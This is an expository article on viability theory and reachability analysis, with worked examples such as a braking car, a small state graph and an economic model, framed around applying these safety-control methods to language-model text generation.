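# Reachability and viability methods for safety, from control theory to language models

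## Dynamical systems, forbidden regions and generated text

Reachability analysis and viability theory are two branches of control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Both start from a region the system must never enter, then work out which situations still allow the system to avoid it and what a controller must do to keep it out. Engineers use them for aircraft, cars and robots. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), reports that work joining control theory to language models, the programs behind chatbots, has picked up since 2023. For a chatbot, the region to avoid would be harmful text.

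The basic difficulty is that a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a car is 30 m from a wall and heading straight for it at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with no room to steer. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 m/s every second. A vehicle with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which here is $400/10 = 40$ m. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car covers 17.5 m in the first second and 12.5 m in the next, and hits the wall at 10 m/s. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same problem for a robot and describes such situations as "geometrically collision-free but dynamically already unsafe".

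### States, actions and disturbances

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to a rule. Its *state* is everything about it at one moment that is needed to determine, or give the odds of, what happens next. For the car, the state is the distance $p$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it, written together as $x = (p, v)$. Distance alone is not enough because the room the car needs to stop depends on its speed. At 15 m/s it would need only 22.5 m, so it could stop within the same 30 m. A course handout from IIT Kanpur defines a state by this property, that once you know it, knowing the past doesn't help you predict the future. A more detailed model may need more variables. If it includes the brakes weakening as they heat up, the state must also include their temperature.

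The *action* is what the controller chooses at each step. Where the choice is continuous, engineers call it a control input and write it $u$. Here $u$ is the deceleration the driver requests, from 0 to 5 m/s². The upper limit matters because a car with unlimited brakes could stop from any distance.

A *disturbance*, $d$, is an influence that the controller does not choose. Suppose the road may slope downhill, cancelling up to 1 m/s² of braking. An engineer can assume the steepest slope all the way, so that the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 50 m. Or the engineer can put a probability distribution on the slope and calculate the probability of stopping in time. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that most work on safe control under uncertainty assumes the worst case within known bounds, and argues that such bounds are uncommon in practice and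 make controllers overly cautious. The choice between these approaches matters more for text than for cars, because language models usually generate text partly by chance.

With these pieces, the rule of change in discrete time is

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t), u(t), d(t)\big),$$

where $t$ counts steps. For the car, with steps of one second and with brake and slope constant within each step, the rule becomes

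$$p(t+1) = p(t) - v(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u(t) - d(t)\big), \qquad v(t+1) = v(t) - \big(u(t) - d(t)\big),$$

for as long as the car keeps moving. Starting from $(30, 20)$ on a flat road with full braking, it gives $(12.5, 15)$, then $(0, 10)$, then $(-7.5, 5)$, which would put the car inside the wall. A sequence of states like this is a *trajectory*.

The continuous counterpart gives the rate of change at every instant (the dot stands for "rate of change of"):

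$$\dot{x}(t) = f\big(x(t), u(t), d(t)\big).$$

The $f$ here is a different function from the one above. For the car, it gives $\dot p = -v$ and $\dot v = -(u - d)$. Physical motion is continuous, and Derajić uses this form for reachability analysis and the safety filters built on it. The discrete form suits controllers that recompute a plan at regular intervals, and Derajić uses it for those. An engineer can derive the discrete form from the continuous law by exact calculation or numerical integration, or fit it to measurements. A discrete model leaves out what happens between steps, so a fast car could pass through a thin obstacle without the collision appearing in the model. Text doesn't have this problem because there is nothing between one token and the next.

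A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. "Brake fully once the wall is 25 m away" is a policy, but a bad one, because it stops a car in time at 15 m/s but not at 20 m/s. The policy, the starting state and the disturbances together determine the whole trajectory.

### The forbidden region

The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm in themselves. For the car these are the states with $p < 0$. All other states make up the *constraint set*. A *margin function* $\ell(x)$ encodes the split in a single number, negative in the failure set and non-negative outside it:

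$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : \ell(x) < 0\}.$$

For the car, $\ell(x) = p$ is the natural choice. A state with a margin of exactly zero has not failed under this convention, which Derajić shares with *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026). Derajić uses it because the measured distance already includes a buffer around the robot, so at zero the buffer is used up but the robot has not yet made contact.

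Many margin functions describe the same failure set. For example, the distance to the nearest obstacle and twice that distance both work. Roboticists usually use the distance itself because sensors can measure it easily. But distance doesn't account for speed, so the doomed car has the same margin, 30, as a car parked 30 m from the wall.

This is why checking for harm at every step does not make a controller safe. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a controller required only to stay out of the failure set may reach a state where it can no longer do so. A driver needs to know the set of states from which the car can still stop, which is smaller than the constraint set.

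### How a language model generates text

A language model is a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. Training tunes the weights so that the model predicts text, and they stay fixed while the model generates text. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer.

The model handles text as *tokens*, entries from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 vocabulary entries for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe an exchange in which a user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, and the model agrees and asks whether morning or afternoon would suit. The reply takes eleven tokens, with "afternoon" split into "after" and "noon".

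To produce one token, the model processes the whole *prefix*, meaning the prompt together with all the tokens generated so far. It first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and includes information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, between 6 and about 100 of them by the count of Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Each layer adds a correction to what it receives:

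$$h_{k+1} = h_k + g_k(h_k),$$

where $h_k$ collects the vectors of all tokens after layer $k$. The correction comes in two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions: for each token it forms a weighted average of content from that token and the ones before it, never from later ones. In the flight example, the position that has to yield "noon" draws almost everything from "after". A small network then reworks each token's vector separately.

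The vector for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. Despite its name, a single hidden state is generally not a state in the control engineer's sense, because what the model generates next also depends on the vectors of the other tokens.

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state $h$ of the final token and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The result is a score for every possible next token, called a logit and written $z_i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

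$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The model does this for the full vocabulary at every step, as Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, and only the differences between logits matter. Adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The number $T$, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can adjust. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 0, it works like this:

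| Temperature | Token A (logit 3) | Token B (logit 2) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

A decoding rule then picks a token from these probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, here A, so the same prefix always leads to the same continuation. This is equivalent to letting the temperature go to zero. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Since softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, token C can turn up at any positive temperature. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes two common modifications that remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose combined probability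 reaches $p$. At temperature 1 and $p = 0.9$, the toy model would keep A and B and could never produce C.

The chosen token joins the end of the prefix, and the whole computation starts again. It stops when the model generates a special end-of-text token, or when it reaches a length limit that the operator has set. (Some models don't work this way. Amo Alonso and Pavone also describe text and image generators that revise an entire passage or picture over several rounds.)

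This loop already has the form of the discrete-time law. The prefix is the obvious choice of state, though some researchers prefer hidden states. With the prefix as the state, $f$ only appends the next token. Farid writes the loop as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. This chain is unusual because the prefix grows at every step, so the chain never returns to an earlier state.

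A transformer's pass through its layers also looks like a dynamical system. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that adding a small correction at each layer resembles the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, with depth in the role of time. Continuous-time mathematics can therefore be applied to the layers, but it reveals little about the text. The pass through the layers is deterministic and has a fixed length, while token generation is usually random and can go on for thousands of steps, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) criticizes control theorists for routinely conflating the two processes.

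A conversation adds another loop around both. The user reads the reply and answers, and the answer becomes part of the next prefix. The model's designers do not control what the user types, or what the user does away from the keyboard.

### When to brake in a conversation

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) compares a car nearing stopped traffic with a chatbot helping a child prepare food. The chatbot could tell the child to get a bowl. That instruction is harmless in itself, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A chatbot that looked further ahead would ask for a microwave-safe bowl. According to Bajcsy and Fisac, the central problem of safety-critical control in both settings is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

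The bowl is a thought experiment, and it is an imperfect match for the car. The car can't stop in time because of its momentum, but the chatbot could still add a warning in its next sentence, and the harm becomes unavoidable only if the child stops reading. Text has no physical momentum, so we need an argument that a prefix can be "too late" in the way that 30 m at 20 m/s is. One argument is that after some prefixes, the model may assign nearly all the probability to continuations that end badly. Another is that the reader can't unread what is already on the screen.

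The question is whether the mathematics used to decide when a driver must brake can also be used to decide which tokens a model should avoid, and under what assumptions. The car was easy to analyze because its state was two numbers, its law fitted on one line, its brakes and the slope of the road had known limits, and the margin could be measured with a tape measure. Language models are easier to analyze in one respect, because anyone who has the weights can compute the exact next-token probabilities for any prefix. Farid points out that a trained transformer can be run millions of times and observed completely, which most engineers cannot do with their machines. In other respects language models are much harder. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss there are about $2 \times 10^{58}$ different sequences of eleven tokens, the length of the flight-booking reply. No instrument measures how far a sentence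 is from harm, and nobody knows a bound on what the user will say next.

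## The viability kernel: where failure can still be avoided

The states from which the car can still stop short of the wall form its *viability kernel*. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the concept in 1985 and made it central to his book *Viability Theory* (1991).

Let $K$ be the constraint set. The viability kernel of $K$ contains every state from which at least one trajectory stays in $K$ for ever:

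$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some choice of actions gives } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

A state is in the viability kernel if at least one trajectory starting from it stays in $K$ forever, even if others leave.

For the car, we can work out the kernel by hand. Take a flat road, so that there are no disturbances, and let $a$ be the maximum deceleration. Suppose first that the wall is at least the stopping distance away, so that $p \ge v^2/(2a)$. If the driver brakes fully, the car stops in time and can then stand there for ever. Now suppose that $p < v^2/(2a)$. Whatever the driver does, the speed after $t$ seconds is at least $v - at$, so by time $v/a$ the car would have to cover at least

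$$\int_0^{v/a} (v - at)\,dt = \frac{v^2}{2a} > p,$$

which means that it hits the wall first. The kernel is therefore

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \Big\{(p, v) : v \ge 0,\; p \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}\Big\}.$$

With $a = 5$, it begins 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s.

Whether failure can still be avoided depends on which controls are available. Turriff and Broucke (2009), in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, find the same parabola, with $a = 1$, for a system with more complicated equations. For that system, the parabola is correct only if the controller must pick one extreme setting and keep it. A controller allowed to switch between the two extremes can recover from some states outside the parabola.

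### Sets that are easy to confuse with the kernel

| Set | Starting states it contains | For the car, with $a = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | All that have not failed yet | $p \ge 0$ |
| Viability kernel | Some trajectory stays in $K$ for ever | $p \ge v^2/10$ |
| Invariance kernel | Every trajectory stays in $K$ for ever | $p \ge 0$ and $v = 0$ |
| Capture basin of a target | Some trajectory reaches the target in finite time, without failing first | $p \ge v^2/10$, if the target is "stopped short of the wall" |

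*Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) defines the last three side by side. The *invariance kernel* is the right set to use when nobody is choosing the actions, or when the person choosing can't be relied on. If the driver might never brake, the car is safe only when parked, and it stays parked because the model has no accelerator.

A state in a target's *capture basin* can reach the target safely, but failure may be unavoidable after that. Suppose the target is "within 10 m of the wall, at any speed". The car at 30 m and 20 m/s is in the capture basin because it reaches the target without crashing, but it crashes soon afterwards. *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) proves that if the target lies inside the viability kernel, so does its whole capture basin. Once part of a kernel is known, computing that part's capture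 basin is therefore a practical way to find more of the kernel.

Stability is a different property from viability. An equilibrium, a state in which the system can rest, is stable if the system stays close to it after a small push. A stable equilibrium can still be unacceptable, such as a wreck embedded in a wall. Conversely, Turriff and Broucke compute a kernel for a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, an unstable position that the pendulum stays near only because the controller keeps correcting. Aubin warns that without such corrections, a trajectory that starts inside the kernel can leave it very quickly if the system is sensitive to small errors.

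### Checking velocities instead of whole trajectories

The definition is hard to apply directly because it refers to infinitely long trajectories. The main theorem of the field replaces it with a test at each state that uses only the velocities available there.

Collect all of those velocities in one set:

$$F(x) = \{f(x, u) : u \text{ is allowed at } x\}, \qquad \dot{x}(t) \in F(x(t)).$$

The expression on the right is a *differential inclusion*. It gives a set of possible velocities at each state, whereas a differential equation gives only one. For the car, the set is $F(p, v) = \{(-v, -u) : 0 \le u \le 5\}$. Every element has the same first component because the brakes affect the position only by changing the speed.

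The test also needs a notion of which directions keep the state in $K$. In discrete time this is easy: a step of length $h$ with velocity $w$ stays in $K$ if $x + hw$ is in $K$. Aubin obtains the continuous version by letting $h$ shrink to zero. The *tangent cone* to $K$ at $x$ is

$$T_K(x) = \Big\{w : \liminf_{h \to 0^+} \frac{d(x + hw, K)}{h} = 0\Big\},$$

where $d$ is the distance to $K$. In words, there are arbitrarily short steps in direction $w$ that miss $K$ by a negligible fraction of their length, if they miss it at all. In the interior of $K$ every direction qualifies. On a smooth stretch of boundary, the directions that qualify point inwards or along the boundary.

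The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved the first theorem of this kind in 1942, for systems with a single continuous velocity at each state. If $K$ is closed, a solution can stay in $K$ from every starting point exactly when the velocity lies in the tangent cone throughout $K$. The viability theorem, which Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, credit to Haddad, extends this to menus. Under the conditions below, a closed set $K$ is viable, meaning that some trajectory from each of its states stays in it for ever, if and only if

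$$F(x) \cap T_K(x) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } x \in K.$$

At least one velocity on the menu has to be tangent or point inwards.

The car's constraint set fails this test. At the wall with $v = 20$, every available velocity has first component $-20$ and so points into the wall. The kernel passes. Write $g = p - v^2/(2a)$, which is zero on the curved boundary. Along a trajectory,

$$\dot g = -v + \frac{v u}{a} = -v\Big(1 - \frac{u}{a}\Big),$$

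which is negative unless $u = a$. So on the boundary exactly one velocity passes, the one for full braking, while in the interior the driver may still coast. (Turning this into a rule for which actions to permit is the job of safe action sets.)

Any closed set that passes the test is a *viability domain*, and the viability kernel is the largest one inside $K$. A driver who plans never to brake harder than 3 m/s² can use the smaller set $p \ge v^2/6$, which also passes. As *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) points out for discrete time, every viability domain approximates the kernel from below. Someone who can't compute the kernel can therefore still prove that a smaller set is safe.

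### What the hypotheses are for

*Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1992) lists the conditions of the viability theorem. If these conditions don't hold, a set can pass the tangency test and still not be viable.

The set $K$ has to be closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. For example, the set of positive numbers is not closed, because its boundary is zero. Since no point of the set lies on the boundary, every direction passes the test, yet a point moving left at speed 1 reaches zero and leaves the set. If the margin function is continuous, counting a margin of exactly zero as safe makes the constraint set closed.

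Velocities may grow at most linearly with the size of the state. Under the law $\dot x = x^2$, which grows faster than that, a point that starts at 1 follows $1/(1 - t)$ and grows to infinity within one second. The point never leaves the number line, but its trajectory does not exist for all time.

The remaining conditions concern the menus of velocities, and an example of Aubin's shows why they matter. A point on a line moves toward $c$ at speed 1 from either side. At $c$, its velocity can be $+1$ or $-1$, but not 0. Either velocity would take it into a region where the only available velocity points back toward $c$. No trajectory can therefore start from $c$, although $c$ is in the interior of $K$ and passes the test.

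*Convexity* excludes this case because it requires every mixture of two available velocities to be available too. The menu at $c$ then includes 0, so the point can rest there. A second condition, the *closed graph*, requires that if velocities available at states approaching $x$ tend to some limit, that limit is available at $x$. (Aubin and Frankowska get this from a continuous $f$ and a closed-graph condition on the allowed controls.) If we remove $+1$ from the original menu at $c$, only $-1$ is left. This menu is convex because it has a single velocity, but it violates the closed-graph condition because it lacks $+1$, the limit from the left. Again, no trajectory can start at $c$.

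The car satisfies all of these conditions. Its menu is a line segment, which is convex, and its velocities grow no faster than $v + 5$. If the brakes could only be fully on or fully off, the menu would be two separate points, which do not form a convex set. A driver could approximate half-braking by pumping the pedal very fast, but could never achieve it exactly.

For invariance, the test changes from "some velocity" to "every velocity", and the conditions change too. Aubin (1987), in *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, requires $F$ to be Lipschitz, which limits how much the set of available velocities can change between nearby states. Without this condition, a set can pass the test without being invariant. For example, take $\dot x = 2\sqrt{|x|}$ and let $K$ contain only the point 0. The only available velocity at 0 is 0, so $K$ passes, but $x = t^2$ is also a solution starting from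 0, and it leaves $K$ immediately.

Discrete-time systems don't require this machinery. A set is viable if every state in it has at least one successor in it, and invariant if every state has all of its successors in it. Aubin calls this characterization a tautology. Viability can still be hard to check in practice, because it requires finding a successor in the set for every state.

### Deleting doomed states

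The discrete test leads directly to an algorithm. Start with the whole constraint set, $K_0 = K$. Delete every state that has no successor left in the set, and repeat:

$$K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : \text{at least one successor of } x \text{ is in } K_n\}.$$

Here is a system with four states besides the failure state F:

- A goes to B or C.
- B goes to F.
- C goes to C or D.
- D goes to B.

The first round removes only B, because its only successor is F. B was D's only remaining successor in the set, so D is removed in the second round. A can still move to C, and C can stay where it is, so no more states are removed. The viability kernel is {A, C}. From A, the controller moves to C and stays there.

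For the invariance kernel, the rule is stricter and deletes every state that has *any* successor outside the current set:

| Round | Left under the viability rule | Left under the invariance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | A, C, D | A, C, D |
| 2 | A, C | C |
| 3 | A, C | none |

The invariance kernel is empty because even C, the best state in the system, allows a move to D, from which failure is certain. The same graph shows how a capture basin can be misleading. With D as the target, the basin is {A, C, D}, but a controller that reaches D can no longer avoid failure.

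After $n$ rounds, the states that remain are those from which the controller can survive $n$ more steps. It can survive none from B and one from D. Stopping early therefore gives a set that contains the kernel but may be too large, which is the unsafe direction to err. With finitely many states this is not a serious problem, because the process stops changing after a finite number of rounds and leaves exactly the kernel, as Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995) note in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*.

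The algorithm can fail to find the kernel when there are infinitely many states. Suppose that a state R has infinitely many successors $S_1, S_2, S_3, \dots$, and that each $S_n$ leads only to a chain of $n$ further states that ends in failure. From R, the controller can avoid failure for any number of steps fixed in advance by choosing a long enough chain, so the algorithm never deletes R. But R is not in the kernel, because every chain eventually ends in failure.

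Compactness rules this out. In a finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre state that the sets $K_n$ shrink to exactly the kernel if $K$ is compact and the successor map has closed values and is upper semicontinuous (roughly, a small change in the state can't suddenly add distant successors). If a state survives every round, its successors in the sets $K_n$ form a shrinking sequence of non-empty compact sets. These sets have a point in common, and that point is a successor that also survives every round. The sets $K_n$ also shrink to the kernel if each state has only finitely many successors, even if there are infinitely many states. At least one successor of a state that survives every round must then survive infinitely many rounds, and hence all of them.

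Frankowska and Quincampoix observe another practical benefit of compactness for their version of the algorithm. If the viability kernel of a compact set is empty, the algorithm removes every state within finitely many rounds, so a computation can prove that failure is unavoidable from every starting point in the set.

### Continuous systems on a computer

The algorithm is harder to apply in continuous time, because a direct version can make no progress. This version deletes the boundary points at which every velocity points outwards, then adds the boundary of what is left to make the set closed again. For the car, it deletes the states at the wall with positive speed, then puts them all back when it closes the set. Frankowska and Quincampoix note that the procedure makes no progress whenever $K$ is the closure of its own interior.

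Their repair is to remove a small ball around each such point, with a radius that provably contains no viable state. For convex $K$ the radius is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{16kM}\,e^{-\varepsilon/(2M)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the menu to the tangent cone, $k$ the Lipschitz constant and $M$ the greatest speed at which the state can change. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, the ball around "at the wall at 20 m/s" has a radius of about 0.75. The kernel at that speed begins 40 m away, so although the sequence converges, it has a long way to go.

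Grid methods instead divide time and space into small steps and run the deletion algorithm on the grid points. A step from one grid point almost never lands exactly on another, so the method counts every grid point within some tolerance as a successor. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre prove that, for sufficiently regular systems, the results converge to the true kernel as the steps shrink, if the tolerance shrinks at a suitable rate. They test this on a point in the plane that drifts away from the origin at a speed equal to its distance from the origin, while the controller can push back with speed up to $c$. The constraint set is a square around the origin. The kernel is the disc of radius $c$, where the push is at least as strong as the drift.

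The tolerance adds successors that the real system doesn't have. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), the computed set generally includes states that are not viable, though their share falls as the grid gets finer. The algorithm in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) instead treats the grid error as a disturbance that the controller must be able to withstand. This gives an inner approximation, in which every point of the cell around a retained grid point is viable.

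Monnet and colleagues object that rounding errors keep even a careful grid method from guaranteeing its result. They use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true value, to handle whole boxes of states at a time. They first prove that small regions around equilibria are viable, then go through the remaining boxes. If some control takes an entire box into the proven region without leaving $K$, the box joins that region. If every control takes the entire box out of $K$, or into boxes already ruled out, they rule it out too. They split any other box in two and try again. Their example, a car on a hilly road with a cliff at each end, has only two state variables. Finding the first regions took 10 seconds and classifying the other boxes took 1 hour 23 minutes, with some still undecided at the chosen precision.

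The main limitation of all these methods is the computation and memory they need. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, five need 10 billion and ten need $10^{20}$. Aubin puts the practical limit for grids at about four or five variables. Better interpolation can improve accuracy. *Approximating Backstop Viability Kernels* reports cases in which a newer scheme's error shrinks as $1/n^2$ with $n$ grid points per variable, compared with $1/n$ for the nearest-neighbour method. But the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Simulating trajectories takes much less memory, but no finite simulation can show that a trajectory stays in $K$ forever.

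The choice of discrete system also matters, because a viability result for a continuous system need not hold for a discrete system that merely resembles it. Aubin compares the growth law $\dot x = r x(1 - x)$ with its discrete analogue $x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n)$. The interval from 0 to 1 is invariant under the growth law for every $r \ge 0$, but under the discrete analogue with $r = 5$, a start at 0.5 leads to 1.25, which is outside the interval. For $r > 4$, the kernel of the discrete system is a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval. A proper discretization with small steps avoids this problem.

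### What viability theory was for

Aubin had in mind economies, ecosystems, evolution and games as much as machines. Such systems must stay within limits at every moment or face what Aubin calls the "death penalty", but often nobody is steering them towards a goal.

Aubin and Frankowska give an economic example with one consumer and one scarce good. Consumption $x$ would grow exponentially if the price $u$ did not restrain it:

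$$\dot x = ax - u, \qquad 0 \le x \le b, \qquad |\dot u| \le c.$$

The limit $c$ on how fast the price can change plays the role of the car's brakes. Take $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. At a price of 0.5, the formula says consumption must not exceed about 0.82, even though the consumption limit is 1. Above 0.82, even if the price rises as fast as it can, consumption passes 1 before the price is high enough to stop it from rising.

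Ecologists face similar problems with fish stocks and lakes. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) considers a committee of four members, each with their own beliefs about the system. It computes a set of states that is viable under all four members' beliefs, with controls that work for every member.

A viability kernel doesn't determine which of several safe trajectories to take. Aubin avoided optimality on the grounds that it presupposes a decision-maker with a criterion and some knowledge of the future. *Viability Theory* instead proposes an *inertia principle*, which keeps the controls constant until viability is at stake. In the economic example, that means leaving the price alone until consumption reaches the critical curve and then raising it at the maximum rate. A driver who followed the principle would coast up to the parabola and then brake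 fully, which is safe if the model is exact but leaves no room for error. A car that never moves is also viable, so an engineer who wants it to reach a destination has to add that aim separately.

A state is either in the kernel or outside it, and the definition doesn't measure how close the state is to failure, though a safety value function does. The definition also doesn't involve probabilities. State C is in the kernel because the controller can choose to stay there. If a coin toss decided between C and D at each step instead, the chance of still being at C after ten steps would be 1 in 1,024, and the system would eventually fail with probability 1.

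## Backward reachable tubes and the safety value function

Viability algorithms start from the constraint set and delete the states from which the system cannot stay inside it. Engineers who work on aircraft and robots more often start from the failure set and work backwards to find the states that lead into it. The two calculations give complementary answers, but the backward one also gives each state a number that measures how narrowly the system will escape failure or how badly it will fail.

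### Sets, tubes and the direction of time

A *forward reachable set* contains the states a system can be in after a given time if it starts in a known region. A *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the system will be in a target region after a given time. A *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which the system will be in the target region at some point within that time. In safety analysis, the target region is the failure set.

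A backward reachable set can leave out starting states that lead to failure before the final step. Suppose a system's margin over six steps is 3, 3, 2, 0.5, −1, 1, where a negative margin means failure. The system fails at the fifth step but has a positive margin at the sixth, so checking only the final state would miss the failure. The starting state is therefore in the backward reachable tube over the six steps but not in the backward reachable set for the sixth.

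*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) shows that computing a separate set for each moment and combining them can miss unavoidable failures. Suppose a truck must cross a forbidden bridge either today or tomorrow, and the driver chooses which day. The driver can avoid being on the bridge on any given day, but can't avoid crossing it altogether. The combined sets miss this failure because each set fixes the time before the driver chooses, whereas a tube lets the time of failure depend on the driver's choice.

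Forward tubes have a different defect. Mitchell's example is a point that drifts to the right at speed 1 and can also move up or down at speed 1, like a boat in a current. The front edge of the starting region is 3 m upstream of a barrier. If the barrier extends 2 m to either side of the boat's line, the positions from which a collision is unavoidable form a triangle that reaches 2 m upstream, so a boat can avoid the barrier from anywhere in the starting region. If the barrier extends 4 m to either side, the triangle reaches 4 m upstream and includes some of the starting positions.

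The forward tube contains each point that some boat from the starting region reaches, whatever the steering signal. From a starting region 8 m wide, it reaches 4 m downstream and touches the narrow barrier, which every boat can miss. From a region 4 m wide, it reaches only 2 m downstream and stops short of the wide barrier, which some boats will hit. The tube gives the wrong answer in both cases because the boat that reaches a point can differ from one steering signal to the next. Mitchell finds that only the backward tube always shows correctly whether a controller can keep a system safe. The forward and backward calculations agree if nobody is steering or if the steering is assumed to be as bad as possible.

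### Who chooses, and who moves last

A tube depends on the rule for who chooses the actions:

| Who chooses | A state is in the tube if | States outside the tube | The car's tube, besides states already failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reliable | some sequence of actions leads to failure | Invariance kernel | every moving car |
| A controller doing its best | every sequence of actions leads to failure | Viability kernel | $p < v^2/10$ |
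| A controller facing a disturbance | the disturbance can force failure whatever the controller does | Worst-case kernel | $p < v^2/8$, with the slope |

Mitchell calls the tube in the top row maximal and the one below it minimal.

The proof that the viability kernel is the complement of the minimal tube takes one line. A state is outside the kernel if no sequence of actions keeps the margin non-negative for ever, and moving the "not" inwards turns each "there exists" into "for all" and the reverse:

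$$\neg\,\exists u(\cdot)\;\forall t \ge 0:\ \ell(x(t)) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \forall u(\cdot)\;\exists t \ge 0:\ \ell(x(t)) < 0.$$

The right-hand side defines the tube with an unlimited horizon. Mitchell proves the same equivalence for finite horizons. The unlimited-horizon tube can still contain states that are in no finite-horizon tube, such as R in the previous section, from which the controller can postpone failure for any number of steps fixed in advance but not forever. The compactness conditions that make the deletion algorithm converge also exclude such states.

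With a disturbance, the order of the moves matters too. A driver comes to a fork, and a tree is about to fall across one of the two roads. Give the open road a margin of 1 and the blocked road a margin of −1. If the tree falls before the driver chooses, the driver takes the other road:

$$\min_d \max_u \ell = 1.$$

If the driver has to commit and the tree can then fall on the chosen road, failure is certain:

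$$\max_u \min_d \ell = -1.$$

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, let the disturbance move last. It follows a *non-anticipative strategy*, which means it may respond to the controller's current action but not to future ones. A real gust of wind doesn't respond to the pilot, but Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, justify the assumption by noting that, of all the disturbances that might occur, one will turn out to be the worst for whatever the controller did. If the assumption is wrong, the tube is too large, which errs on the side of caution. The method can be very cautious, for example by treating an unknown constant, such as the weight of the luggage, as if it could change from one instant to the next. For the car on the slope, the order makes no difference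 because the steepest slope is the worst one however hard the driver brakes.

In the graph with states A to D, the viability kernel was {A, C} because the controller could move to C and stay there. Now suppose a disturbance can make an attempt to stay at C slip to D. We then keep a state only if it has an action whose possible outcomes are *all* still in the set. B is removed in the first round and D in the second, as before. C is removed in the third, since staying might lead to D and the only other action certainly does. A then has no action that keeps it in the set, so the fourth round removes it and the worst-case kernel is empty.

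The result would be the same if the slip happened once in a million attempts, because worst-case analysis ignores how likely a disturbance is. This matters for sampled text, where almost any token has a nonzero probability.

### How much room is left

The *safety value function* gives the smallest margin that will occur from a state onwards if the controller does its best to keep that margin large:

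$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell\big(x(t)\big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies. If there is a disturbance, the minimum also runs over what it might do.

The best policy for the car is to brake fully. The smallest margin is then the distance left when it stops, so $V = p - v^2/10$. The margin function gives the same score to a car 30 m from the wall whether it is parked or moving at 15 or 20 m/s, but the value is 30 when it is parked, 7.5 at 15 m/s and −10 at 20 m/s. The value of −10 means that the car would need another 10 m to stop in time.

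The viability kernel is the set where $V \ge 0$, and the tube is the set where $V < 0$. Many papers count a margin of exactly zero as failure, which moves the boundary from the kernel to the tube. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) uses the convention followed here and describes $V$ as the least conservative certificate, because the set where $V \ge 0$ contains every set in which a controller can keep the system safe. The sign of $V$ matters more than its size, which depends on the units. Measuring the distance to the wall in feet instead of metres would more than triple the value without changing which states are safe.

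In discrete time, $V$ obeys a simple recursion. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

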